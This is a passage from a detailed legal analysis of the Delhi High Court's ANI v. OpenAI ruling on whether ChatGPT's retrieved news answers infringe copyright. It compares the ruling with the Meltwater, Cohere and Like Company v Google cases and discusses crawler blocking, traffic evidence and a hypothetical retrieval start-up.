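Even an answer that uses little of ANI's wording might be an adaptation, and the owner also has the exclusive right to adapt the work. Under section 2(a), adapting a literary work includes "any abridgement of the work", and adapting any work includes using it in a way that involves "re-arrangement or alteration". The second phrase fits ANI's unanswered argument that ChatGPT merely rearranged ANI's text.

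The statute doesn't define "abridgement". If every summary counted as one, ANI could stop anyone from publishing the gist of its ferry report, even though the gist is facts that nobody owns. The right to adapt a work would then override the rule that copyright protects only expression. A sensible court would limit the term to a shorter version that keeps a substantial part of the author's contribution, such as the selection and order of material and the striking phrases.

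If ANI published a 3,000-word investigation into why coastal ferries keep losing anchors, a two-sentence answer giving the cause would not be an abridgement on this reading. A 500-word answer that went through the same interviews in the same order, with the same anecdotes and a lightly reworded conclusion, might well be one, though both answers could have few phrases in common with the article.

This claim would depart less from Justice Bansal's approach than it appears to. Summarising *R.G. Anand*, he wrote that a "transparent rephrasing" of a substantial part of a work infringes. A close abridgement is a rephrasing of that kind, so the ordinary reproduction right may already cover it. The separate right over abridgements helps ANI mainly by focusing the court on what a summary keeps, which a search for matching sentences would miss.

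The phrase "re-arrangement or alteration" is wider and, read literally, might even cover converting an article into tokens or vectors. ANI argued something close to this about training, and OpenAI disputed it. The phrase adds little for a retrieved answer, because an alteration that leaves nothing recognisable of ANI's expression takes no substantial part of it.

OpenAI's best authority is the Delhi High Court's decision in *B.D. Bhandari*, which concerned guidebooks to university textbooks. The court allowed guidebooks that explained the material and served a substantially different purpose, but not ones that reproduced much of the textbook and added little. Under that reasoning, an answer that draws on ANI's report to explain maritime insurance would be allowed. An answer to "what happened to the Karwar ferry?" has much the same purpose as the report, so OpenAI would have to rely on how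 little it took from the report.

The court could consider this question in ANI's appeal. According to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*, the agency relies on its rights to store, reproduce, adapt and translate its works. The article doesn't mention the right to communicate them to the public.

### Could ChatGPT be reporting the news?

Section 52(1)(a) permits fair dealing for reporting current events and current affairs. OpenAI relied only on the private-use clause, but the reporting clause would suit many retrieved answers better because it was written for people who report news to the public.

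Justice Bansal's reasoning would help OpenAI rely on the reporting clause. He held that the three purposes in section 52(1)(a) are alternatives, and gave the example of a journalist or news agency, which may rely on the clause even though it is paid. He also interpreted "research" to include machine learning, on the principle that courts should read old statutes in light of new technology. By the same reasoning, "reporting" can presumably include software's account of a bail hearing.

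The dealing must also be fair, which is harder to show. In *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News* (2008), the Delhi High Court noted three factors from English law: whether the use competes commercially with the owner's own exploitation of the work, whether the work was already public, and how much of it the defendant took and how important that part was. ANI's freely available articles were already public, and a one-sentence answer takes very little. Competition is the main problem. ANI sells its reports to organisations that report the news, and if they could all copy its text as "reporting", it would have no business left.

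In *Super Cassettes v. Chintamani Rao*, the court asked whether the defendant had contributed any intellectual effort of its own. ANI would argue that a chatbot contributes none. OpenAI could point to an answer that compares several outlets' accounts and notes where they disagree, which is more than many people do when they rewrite agency copy.

The clause could therefore protect a short quotation in an answer about this morning's news, but it would not protect a whole article. It also would not cover the many retrieved answers that aren't about current events, such as a recipe or a profile of a retired wrestler.

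### Does the defence of training extend to retrieval?

Justice Bansal treated OpenAI's training copies as fair dealing largely because of what OpenAI did with them. He found that OpenAI kept the works in a closed space that only the models could access, where no human could read or download them, so he called the use "purely private". He also found that OpenAI had used ANI's works only for training, since nobody had shown him any other use.

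Justice Bansal relied on the closed space to distinguish *TIPS Industries v. Wynk Music*, in which the Bombay High Court refused the private-use defence to a music streaming service. Wynk had argued that its customers listened to the songs privately. Justice Bansal accepted that this was no defence for a company that supplied copyrighted songs to third parties, but he contrasted Wynk with OpenAI, which never gave its training data to anyone. He distinguished a case about a publisher of old examination papers in the same way, because the publisher could not rely on the students' purpose of private study.

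Retrieval changes both findings. The software fetches an article because a user wants to know what is in it, and part of the article may appear on the user's screen. Retrieval is also a use other than training. Justice Bansal wrote in paragraph 84 that ChatGPT retrieves relevant data from ANI's website and generates responses from it, and in paragraph 246 he compared ChatGPT to a search engine that provides snippets of news. Those passages are hard to reconcile with his conclusion in paragraph 243 that OpenAI stored ANI's works only for training.

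OpenAI can reconcile them by treating the training dataset and the pages that ChatGPT fetches as separate sets of copies. Paragraph 243 is then correct about the dataset, which stays closed regardless of how the search function works. This is probably what the judge meant, and it protects his ruling on training. But the ruling then doesn't cover the fetched pages, and OpenAI would have to defend those separately.

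It has a good argument for doing so. Justice Bansal observed that research usually takes place in private before publication, as when an academic reads before writing a book or a judge before writing a judgment. Retrieval fits that description better than training does, because the system finds sources on a particular question and writes an answer from them, and the user sees the answer rather than the sources. On this view, the context is also a closed space, and the copy in it is private.

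The argument succeeds only if the answer resembles the scholar's book more than the photocopy. If ChatGPT passes on substantial parts of the page, OpenAI is supplying ANI's work to a third party and is much closer to Wynk's position. Intepat infers from the judgment that the private-use reasoning would not cover a system that gives third parties access to its stored corpus. That seems right for a product that displays the passages it finds, but it is less clear for one that shows only its own paraphrase, because nobody outside the system can then read the corpus.

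OpenAI could also argue that it copies on behalf of users doing their own research. The cases about Wynk and the examination papers go against this argument, but the Delhi High Court was more lenient towards a photocopying shop at the University of Delhi, rejecting the argument that teachers and pupils could not use an intermediary to make copies for them. That case concerned a different exception, for copying in the course of instruction, to which the fairness test doesn't apply. It would help OpenAI more with a student's question than with a request for the day's headlines, and even for the student's question it would apply only by analogy.

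The test of fairness would be harder to meet. In training, the ferry report is one of a vast number of texts from which a model learns general patterns, and almost any other report could replace it. In retrieval, ChatGPT uses this particular report for its news, often on the day when that news is most valuable to ANI. ANI complained that it was losing readers and advertising revenue to ChatGPT's quotations and summaries.

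Justice Bansal considered this kind of harm and concluded that ChatGPT's answers did not substitute for ANI's articles, because they offered only summaries or snippets with a reference to the website. He also noted that ANI had produced no evidence of lost revenue. OpenAI can rely on that finding for short answers with links. The finding would be much less useful if an answer were so complete that the reader had no reason to follow the link, or if ANI produced figures showing that readers had stopped following links. Those figures may be hard to obtain, since OpenAI told the court that it had blocked ANI's website from ChatGPT's search. ANI would need traffic records from before the block, or evidence that ChatGPT was sending fewer readers to the subscribers who publish its stories.

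## How have courts in other countries treated retrieved answers?

Judges and court advisers in other countries have been more willing than Justice Bansal to accept that a summary of a retrieved news article can infringe copyright. But none of the three foreign cases closest to ANI's has produced a final ruling against a chatbot. The oldest concerned a news-monitoring service that used no language model. In the second, the parties were still exchanging documents in June 2026, and the third awaits judgment.

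| Case | Product | Evidence of copying | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (New York, 2013) | News monitoring by email and website | Verbatim excerpts from 33 articles | Judgment without a trial | Not fair use; the parties then settled |
| *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* (New York, 2025) | Language models with web search | 75 examples, 50 of them allegedly verbatim | Motion to dismiss part of the suit | The claim over summaries continues |
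| *Like Company v. Google* (EU Court of Justice) | Gemini chatbot | One summary of one article | Adviser's opinion, November 2026 | Retrieved answers can infringe, but this one probably didn't; judgment pending |
| *ANI v. OpenAI* (Delhi, 2026) | ChatGPT | Nine illustrations, of which the judge examined two | Interim injunction | No substantial copying; appeal pending |

ANI's counsel cited both American cases in his reply to OpenAI, and the judge distinguished each in a single paragraph. The European opinion came out three months after the judgment.

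### Meltwater's excerpts

Meltwater sold news monitoring to businesses. Its crawlers copied articles from news websites, and its subscribers received links and excerpts that matched their search terms. The excerpts usually included the opening of the story and the passage around the term. ChatGPT's search begins in much the same way. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, sued Meltwater over its use of 33 articles. The excerpts made up from 4.5 to 61 per cent of an article.

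Meltwater's main defence was fair use, an open-ended exception in American copyright law. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, which copies pages to help people find them. Judge Denise Cote rejected the comparison because subscribers used the excerpts as a news digest and very rarely followed the links. Meltwater also competed with companies that paid the AP for the same material. The parties settled later in 2013, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

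ANI's counsel cited the case to argue that a computer-made summary without added commentary is not transformative, meaning it doesn't give the work a new purpose or character. The case doesn't support a claim that broad, because Meltwater copied sentences rather than summarising them. Justice Bansal could fairly reply that ChatGPT had not reproduced ANI's text in this way.

But his account makes Meltwater's copying sound more extensive than it was. He wrote that Meltwater had reproduced 33 articles verbatim, although he had said earlier in the same paragraph that it supplied excerpts. The smallest excerpt was less than a twentieth of the article it came from. When he examined the interview with Saroj Devi, he counted it in OpenAI's favour that the rest of ANI's article had not been copied. By the same reasoning, some of Meltwater's excerpts might not have infringed.

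He also observed that Meltwater did not involve an LLM scraping data. This makes little difference for a retrieved answer, because a paragraph copied from a fetched page is the same whether a language model or a simpler program selected it.

ANI could have made better use of AP v. Meltwater to argue that ChatGPT replaces its sources. Justice Bansal thought it didn't, partly because its answers refer readers to the source's website. Meltwater also provided links, but the AP had figures showing that hardly anyone clicked on them. ANI offered only what Justice Bansal called "bare averments" that it had lost business.

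### Cohere's summaries

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and runs a chatbot. Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, sued it in New York in February 2025 (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). They accused it of training on more than 4,000 of their works and giving users large parts of articles. Engadget's *Major publishers sue AI startup Cohere over copyright infringement* reports that they want the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, which would be $600 million for 4,000 works.

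They had collected far more evidence about answers than ANI had. By Justice Bansal's count, they gave 75 instances of copying and alleged that 50 were verbatim. They also complained of "substitutive summaries", which they said were close enough to the articles to replace them.

Cohere asked the court to dismiss only parts of the suit. It did not challenge the claims about training or about crawling websites to answer questions in real time, according to *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, a statement by the News Media Alliance, the trade body that organised the suit. *Déjà Sue* (2025), by the law firm Miller Johnson, explains that Cohere challenged the claim of direct copying only as it applied to the summaries. Much like OpenAI in Delhi, Cohere argued that its model, Command, put the facts into new sentences, and that any of the publishers' wording it kept was too little to infringe.

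Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the argument on 13 November 2025. Tobitt reports that she found the publishers had adequately alleged that the answers were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles. At this stage an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim. Cohere could still win when a court compares the summaries with the articles.

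Justice Bansal had good reason to distinguish the case by this difference in stage, because the publishers only had to state a plausible claim, while ANI had to show that it was likely to win. His other reason is weaker. He mentioned the 50 allegedly verbatim instances and wrote that "hence" the motion had failed. But Cohere had not asked Judge McMahon to dismiss the claim over verbatim copies, so those instances can't fully explain a ruling about summaries.

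ANI had cited the case because it treats a close summary as a possible infringement. The judge didn't respond to that argument, though his summary of *R.G. Anand* is consistent with it. But neither of the examples he examined closely rephrased an article, which made the argument hard for ANI to use.

Earlier, in April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the same New York court dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of its articles, because he thought they differed too much from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. ChatGPT's four one-sentence updates from ANI's website are much closer to those bullet points than to a substitute for an article, so ANI might have lost that part of its case in New York too, and at an earlier stage.

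The two courts also reacted differently to how the plaintiffs had obtained their evidence. Cohere objected that the publishers' investigations had breached its terms of use, an issue discussed in the ChatGPT Is Eating the World blog post *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* (2025). Judge McMahon found the allegations sufficient and accepted the publishers' point that outsiders can't see the record of what Command's users receive. ANI couldn't see what ChatGPT's users receive either, but Justice Bansal called ANI's request for Saroj Devi's exact words adversarial. The American approach is more realistic about what an outsider can collect before a lawsuit. But it doesn't make test prompts good evidence of what ordinary users see, which Judge McMahon didn't have to decide.

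She also let the publishers pursue trademark claims over articles that Command had invented and presented under their names. In one example, the model confused the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia. ANI's counsel compared this to passing off, which means presenting one's own goods as somebody else's. ANI had a similar complaint about the interview that Rahul Gandhi never gave. That complaint does not concern copying, however, and Justice Bansal did not discuss the comparison in his paragraph on Cohere.

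In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in newsrooms, according to *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026).

### Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft

Perplexity, an American company, offers a chatbot that searches the web for each question and writes an answer with links to its sources. Suits against it therefore raise the issue of retrieval more directly than ANI's does. The News Corp companies that own The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued it in October 2024, and The New York Times followed in December 2025. In August 2025 a judge in New York refused to dismiss or transfer the News Corp suit. The judge was deciding where the case should be heard and did not rule on whether Perplexity's answers infringe.

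The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in 2023 for training models on its articles. It also complained that their chatbots, when connected to Microsoft's search engine Bing, displayed long extracts or close paraphrases of the articles. This second complaint concerns retrieval and doesn't depend on memorization. It resembles the claim that ANI argued at the hearings but hadn't pleaded.

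Judge Stein has not settled the main defence, fair use. Renton Reporter's *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026), an opinion column that favours the publishers, treated it as an open question in July 2026. By then, The New York Times had spent more than 28 million dollars on its suit. Publishers have kept suing. *Local Publishers Say OpenAI, Microsoft Stole Their News* (Clough, 2026) reports that 35 owners of about 400 local papers sued in June 2026, and more than two dozen regional, local and trade publishers sued in September. Both groups object to the copying of their articles for training.

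One ruling in that litigation does affect retrieval. In December 2025, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed some of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims and let others continue. One dismissed claim accused OpenAI of circumventing a technical barrier by ignoring the instructions to crawlers in robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't stop anyone from walking on it. Under this ruling, a publisher can still sue over the copying itself, but it has no extra claim merely because a crawler ignored the file.

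The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, discussed retrieval in May 2025 in the part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on training. It considered retrieval separately from training because a system that fetches works while answering is more likely to put protected expression into the answer. It thought such a use less likely to be transformative when the purpose is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it is to provide links. This is close to Judge Cote's reasoning about Meltwater, but extends it from excerpts to summaries. The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and courts don't have to follow it.

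This analysis addresses a different question from Justice Bansal's finding. Fair use matters only if the defendant has copied protected expression, and he held that ANI's examples did not show such copying. The Office's view would help ANI more if an Indian court found substantial copying and OpenAI then argued that the answer was fair dealing.

### Gemini's summary of the dolphin story

The European case began with an article published in July 2023 on one of Like Company's ad-funded Hungarian websites. It reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer included details that were not in the article: a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics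 who feared that the dolphins would not adapt.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the case as one about a chatbot that displayed text partly identical to text on a publisher's website. The example is an odd one for a publisher to choose, though, because so much of the answer came from neither the publisher's wording nor its facts.

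Like Company relied on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in the article. A 2019 EU directive gives this right to publishers established in a member state, letting them control whether online services can copy their publications and make them available to the public. The Hungarian court hearing the case asked the EU Court of Justice how the right applies to chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the Court of Justice received the request in April 2025 and held the hearing on 10 March 2026.

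Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow it. In *Setback for Google*, Landauro and Foo (2026) expected the judgment within months.

Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, regarded the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the articles in the case. He still said provisionally that the EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training. He then focused on retrieval, considering the copy that the software fetches separately from the answer that the user reads.

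In his view, the text-mining exception does not cover the fetched copy, but a different exception for temporary copies may. *AI And Copyright* (2026), an account of the opinion by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the main conditions for this second exception when the publisher has not agreed to the use. Google must have had lawful access to the page, and the end use must be lawful. Google would lose the exception if it bypassed a paywall or another effective barrier to scraping, or if the answer itself took too much from the page.

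Under this approach, whether the fetched copy is lawful depends partly on the answer. If a chatbot fetched the whole of the invented ferry report but described the lost anchor in its own words, the temporary copy would probably be lawful. If it retold the report closely enough to replace it, the copy and the answer would both infringe. To reach the same result, an Indian court would have to read "purely" generously in the exception for transient storage, or rely on fair dealing.

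The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that the publisher's right covers an article's form of expression but not the facts. An answer reproduces the article if that form of expression remains so recognisable that the user no longer needs the original. Individual words and very short extracts are not enough to count as reproduction. Paraphrase is not automatically a defence, because a language model can reword almost anything.

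The publisher has to prove both that the answer reproduces recognisable expression from the article and that it substitutes for the article. "A lost anchor delayed the Karwar ferry by eleven hours" may satisfy everyone who wondered about the ferry, but it takes only facts, so lost traffic alone would not make it an infringement. A claim over one striking sentence quoted from a long investigation also fails, because people would still need to read the investigation.

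Like Justice Bansal's comparison of whole works, this test could allow a chatbot to copy the best paragraphs of a long article, because the reader would still have good reason to open the article. Readers also want different things from the same article, so a court would have to decide which readers' needs count. Szpunar accepts that there will be a grey area.

For the separate right of making available to the public, he requires the recognisable expression to appear systematically in answers about the article, not just in an isolated instance. Indian law leaves open how often ChatGPT would have to quote a report before OpenAI had made it available to the public, and his test offers one possible answer.

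Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against them. Occasional accidental infringements would not be enough, but Google could not avoid responsibility by blaming the user for having asked.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly agree to chatbots using them. He recognised that a publisher that blocks bots may become harder to find in search engines. Justice Bansal likewise accepted that free articles keep their copyright. But when he considered whether to grant an injunction, he counted ANI's failure to block OpenAI's crawlers against it, and he did not discuss the readers a publisher might lose by blocking them.

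The opinion did little to help Like Company on the facts of its case. The dolphin summary did not appear to retain the article's recognisable expression, and Google seemed to have suitable safeguards, though the Hungarian court will decide both points. ANI's two examples would probably fail as well, because the four updates reworded the headlines and the partial quotation from Saroj Devi may have been too short to count. ANI also may not hold the press publishers' right, because it is an Indian agency.

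### Statute, evidence and stage

The amount of text reproduced explains much of the difference in results. Meltwater sent out verbatim excerpts and Cohere's model allegedly produced dozens of verbatim copies, while Justice Bansal found only part of one quotation in ChatGPT's answers. Because this is a difference in evidence, an Indian court that saw 50 near-verbatim answers could find infringement under *R.G. Anand* without relying on foreign law. The law was more favourable to Like Company than to ANI, but its example of copying was weaker and will probably fail too.

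Judge McMahon, Szpunar and Justice Bansal disagree less than their results suggest about whether a summary can infringe. All three leave facts free and would object to a close enough rewording of the expression. Judge McMahon ruled for the publishers largely because, at that stage of the case, she had to take their description of the summaries as true. Szpunar was advising on the law in general, so he could say that retrieved answers may infringe without finding that any had. Only Justice Bansal had to compare actual answers with the articles and decide whether to restrain the defendant.

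Who makes the copy depends more on statute and case law. Meltwater's own software selected and sent the excerpts, so Meltwater was plainly the one copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that the publishers are suing Cohere both for copying directly and for contributing to infringement by its users. Szpunar would look at the provider's business model and safeguards. Justice Bansal did not need to allocate responsibility for ChatGPT's answers because he found no infringing answer.

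The statutes differ most on products that replace their source. In the United States, replacement counts against a defendant who pleads fair use. Szpunar makes it part of the definition of copying under the press publishers' right, so a publisher has no claim over an answer if readers still need its article. In India, replacement bears on whether a dealing is fair, and Justice Bansal considered it only when he decided whether OpenAI's training was fair. If ChatGPT copied a substantial part of an ANI report, ANI would not have to prove that readers had stopped visiting its website to establish infringement. OpenAI could use their continued visits to argue that the dealing was fair, but only after showing that the answer served one of the purposes listed in section 52.

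## What does the ruling mean for companies that sell retrieval-based answers?

The ruling offers some help to a company that answers questions from live web pages if its answers are short, reworded and linked to pages anyone can read for free. It helps much less if the company displays long passages, and not at all if its product attributes invented stories to a news agency. Patel (2026), in *OpenAI ruling shifts India's AI copyright fight from training to outputs*, expects answers to become the main issue in Indian AI copyright disputes, which would put companies at risk even if they never train a model.

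Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru sells a service called QuayBrief to insurers and freight companies. The start-up rents a language model from another developer. When a customer asks a question, QuayBrief searches the web, fetches pages and writes an answer. A customer asks why the Karwar ferry was late. QuayBrief fetches ANI's 300-word report and replies, "The ferry lost an anchor at sea and arrived eleven hours late," with a link to ANI's page.

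### The facts that helped OpenAI

QuayBrief's answer looks much like the ones Justice Bansal excused, but he used the facts in OpenAI's favour to decide several different questions.

| Fact | What the judge used it for |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT reworded ANI's reports | Finding no substantial copying in the answers |
| The matching part of the interview was short | Finding no substantial copying in the answers |
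| ChatGPT referred users to ANI's website | Finding that ChatGPT did not replace ANI's articles, so training was fair |
| ANI's pages were free to read | Rejecting the claim that OpenAI held unlawfully obtained copies |
| ANI proved no lost business | Finding that training was fair, and refusing an injunction |

Only the rewording and the short extract affect whether an answer copies an article. A copied paragraph is still a copy if there is a link under it. The judge considered links and lost business mainly when he asked whether OpenAI's training was fair. QuayBrief doesn't train any models, so it would have to persuade another court to apply that reasoning to the pages it fetches.

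### Changing one fact at a time

If QuayBrief quoted six paragraphs of the ferry report, the finding on ChatGPT's answers would no longer help it, because six paragraphs could be most of a 300-word story. QuayBrief would need a fair dealing defence. Justice Bansal cited *Authors Guild v. Google*, an American case about a searchable collection of scanned books, to support his view that ChatGPT doesn't replace ANI's articles. He noted that Google showed the public only a limited amount of text, so six paragraphs would be hard to defend by relying on that case. A long quotation from the ferry's captain might be safer, since the judge thought that Saroj Devi's words belonged to her and not to ANI.

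If QuayBrief copied paywalled articles, it would also lose part of OpenAI's defence. ANI had argued that fair dealing could not protect copies obtained without permission. Justice Bansal replied that the statute requires a non-infringing copy only for computer programs, which would help QuayBrief even with a paywalled article. But he added that OpenAI had copied freely available pages and that ANI did not accuse it of breaking through a paywall. If QuayBrief broke through one, a court could count that against it when deciding whether its dealing was fair. Section 65A of the Copyright Act also makes it an offence to circumvent an effective technological measure with the intention of infringing copyright. Paying for a subscription would avoid this problem, though QuayBrief might still breach the subscription's terms by using one account to serve hundreds of customers.

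QuayBrief might also store every article it fetches to answer later questions faster. Like OpenAI's training data, the archive could be closed to people, but QuayBrief would use it to answer customers' questions, not for training. *Authors Guild* is a helpful comparison because Google kept digital copies of the books and displayed only snippets, but it is a weak authority in India. As Justice Bansal recorded, the Delhi High Court had earlier held that American decisions applying the fair use test had no persuasive value there. If customers could open the stored articles, QuayBrief would be running an unlicensed news archive, and the argument about a closed space would fail. Deleting each article after answering the question is safer than storing it.

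If QuayBrief removed the link, its two-sentence answer still would not be a copy, because the answer contains only facts. But QuayBrief would have a weaker claim that it helps readers find ANI's report, and it could not easily rely on the statutory exception for storage that provides links. Customers would also find it harder to notice a mistake.

A full summary is the hardest of these changes to assess. Suppose the customer writes, "Summarise ANI's report so that I don't have to open it." For the short ferry report, QuayBrief could probably give all the facts in its own words and order. Retelling each interview in ANI's 3,000-word investigation into lost anchors would be riskier. The request would also make it hard for QuayBrief to deny that its answer replaces the article.

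QuayBrief sells answers about shipping news, so it also competes with a news agency much more directly than ChatGPT does, and better wording can't fix that disadvantage. Justice Bansal contrasted ANI's business, which is limited to news, with ChatGPT's many functions, such as translation and research. ANI had also argued that OpenAI's conduct limited ANI's ability to sell AI summaries of its articles. The judge recorded this argument but did not answer it. It would be a serious one against QuayBrief, especially if ANI already sold such summaries.

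### What blocking a crawler does

OpenAI gives separate names to the programs that collect pages for training, index them for search and open them at a user's request. A publisher can use those names to set rules for each program in robots.txt.

| Name | Purpose | Effect of a block |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collecting text for training | Tells OpenAI not to use the site's content for training |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finding pages for ChatGPT's search | Keeps the site out of search answers, though a navigational link may remain |
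| ChatGPT-User | Opening pages when a user's request requires it | Uncertain, because OpenAI no longer lists it with the crawlers that robots.txt controls |

OpenAI describes the settings for training and search as independent in its crawler documentation, so a newspaper can refuse training and stay in ChatGPT's search results. Blocking only GPTBot, the training crawler, therefore doesn't keep a publisher's articles out of ChatGPT's answers. ICODA's *Check if your brand is visible to AI Search* quotes OpenAI's rule that sites blocking the search crawler won't appear in search answers. A change to the search setting takes about 24 hours. It is less clear whether robots.txt still applies to ChatGPT-User, because OpenAI removed wording that had said so on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

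If a site allows both of OpenAI's main crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search. The training copies and the retrieved pages may therefore begin as the same download, even if OpenAI later stores and uses them separately. This makes it harder to defend them as entirely separate.

Justice Bansal counted ANI's failure to block OpenAI's crawlers only against its request for an injunction, so QuayBrief can't treat a missing block as a licence. If QuayBrief ignored a publisher's block, it would lose an argument that helped OpenAI. It should publish its crawlers' names, let publishers control each use separately, and keep dated records of what each site allowed.

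Expecting every publisher to do this is rather demanding. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, about 13 per cent had explicit rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. The sample covers websites generally, so the rate for news publishers may be quite different. The guide also warns that robots.txt is not a security barrier and that publishers should keep login controls on paywalled articles.

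Accounts differ on when OpenAI put ANI's site on its own blocklist. BusinessWorld's *ANI accuses OpenAI of using content without permission* (2024) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said in emails that the site was blocked from future training in September 2024, while CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026) gives October. After OpenAI extended the block to search, ChatGPT displayed a disclaimer when a user asked for updates only from ANI, according to the *ANI v OpenAI* commentary on the hearings.

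OpenAI's block on scraping ANI's site helped OpenAI by making an urgent order look less necessary. But it does not give ANI lasting protection, because a company can reverse a voluntary block. ANI told the appeal judges that OpenAI's promise not to scrape its site had lasted until the July judgment. In September 2026, the judges declined to order OpenAI to continue the arrangement without first hearing from the company, Hindustan Times reported.

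### Copies on subscribers' websites

A robots.txt file applies only to the host, or web address, that serves it, so even a subdomain needs its own file. If ANI's file blocked QuayBrief, the software could still find the same 300 words on the websites of forty newspapers that subscribe to ANI.

Justice Bansal thought that newspapers might have commercial reasons for leaving their sites open to OpenAI, such as wanting readers to find them through ChatGPT's search. But a newspaper's choice to leave its site open does not amount to consent from ANI. Since subscribers may not resell ANI's material, the newspaper has no right to license ANI's text to QuayBrief.

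QuayBrief could reduce the problem by blocking individual articles as well as whole websites. Its software could look for ANI's credit line, or compare each fetched page with text fingerprints that ANI supplied. These checks would miss some heavily edited copies and might wrongly exclude stories that only quote ANI. ANI could also require subscribers to block particular crawlers when it renews their contracts, though some newspapers might refuse or ask for a lower price.

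### Do AI answers reduce visits to news sites?

ANI's argument that ChatGPT diverted readers from ANI's website failed for lack of evidence. OpenAI had replied that ChatGPT sent readers to ANI, according to CMS. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* includes advertising income among the losses that ANI failed to show, but the judge didn't mention advertising income separately in the findings.

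Evidence from Google searches suggests that the harm ANI described is plausible. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed nearly 69,000 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

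At those rates, 10,000 searches without summaries would produce about 1,500 website visits from the ordinary results, while 10,000 with summaries would produce about 900 at most. But the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google tends to show them for particular kinds of query, and people may click less after those queries anyway. The study also covered Google searches of every kind, not ChatGPT use, and did not measure ANI's readership. It gives good reason to doubt that links preserve a publisher's traffic, but it can't replace evidence of ANI's own losses.

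The lack of evidence didn't justify the judge's conclusion that OpenAI's use would not cause ANI actual or potential damage. ANI's failure to prove a loss was enough to defeat its application, but it didn't show that no loss had occurred or would occur.

ANI could test whether ChatGPT affected its traffic by looking at what happened after OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from searching ANI's website. If ANI has records of visits from before and after the block, it could compare them with visits to similar news sites that ChatGPT could still search. A rise in ANI's direct traffic relative to those sites would support its claim that ChatGPT had been taking readers. A fall in total visits would support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had been sending readers to ANI. Elections, sporting events and subscribers' copies of ANI's stories would complicate the comparison, so ANI would need records covering several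 months.

Showing that a publisher lost readers would still not prove copying. In *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary on the hearings, Vishno Sudheendra argues that copyright does not guarantee readership or protect a publisher from legitimate competition. He is right about QuayBrief's two-sentence answer, which takes only facts. If QuayBrief quoted the six paragraphs, ANI could use the lost visits to argue that the dealing was unfair. exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026) quotes the lawyer Soumya Singh, who expects publishers to focus at trial on market harm, copied expression and unfair substitution. QuayBrief should therefore record how often customers follow its links, though the records could help ANI if very few do.

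### How accurately do chatbots attribute news?

A link helps the publisher only if it leads to the right article. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving them extracts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

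Some tools linked to syndicated copies instead of the original publisher's page. If the story were ANI's, such a link would send the reader and any advertising revenue to the subscriber that republished it. The test was harder than QuayBrief's usual task because the tools had to find the source of an extract rather than cite a page they had already fetched.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) tested AI assistants on more ordinary questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with under 25 per cent for each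 of the other assistants.

Both studies tested products from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so these rates don't describe today's products. But the large gap between Gemini and the others suggests that a product's design affects the rates a good deal. QuayBrief would need to test its own answers, and repeat the tests whenever it changed its model or search service.

### Invented stories

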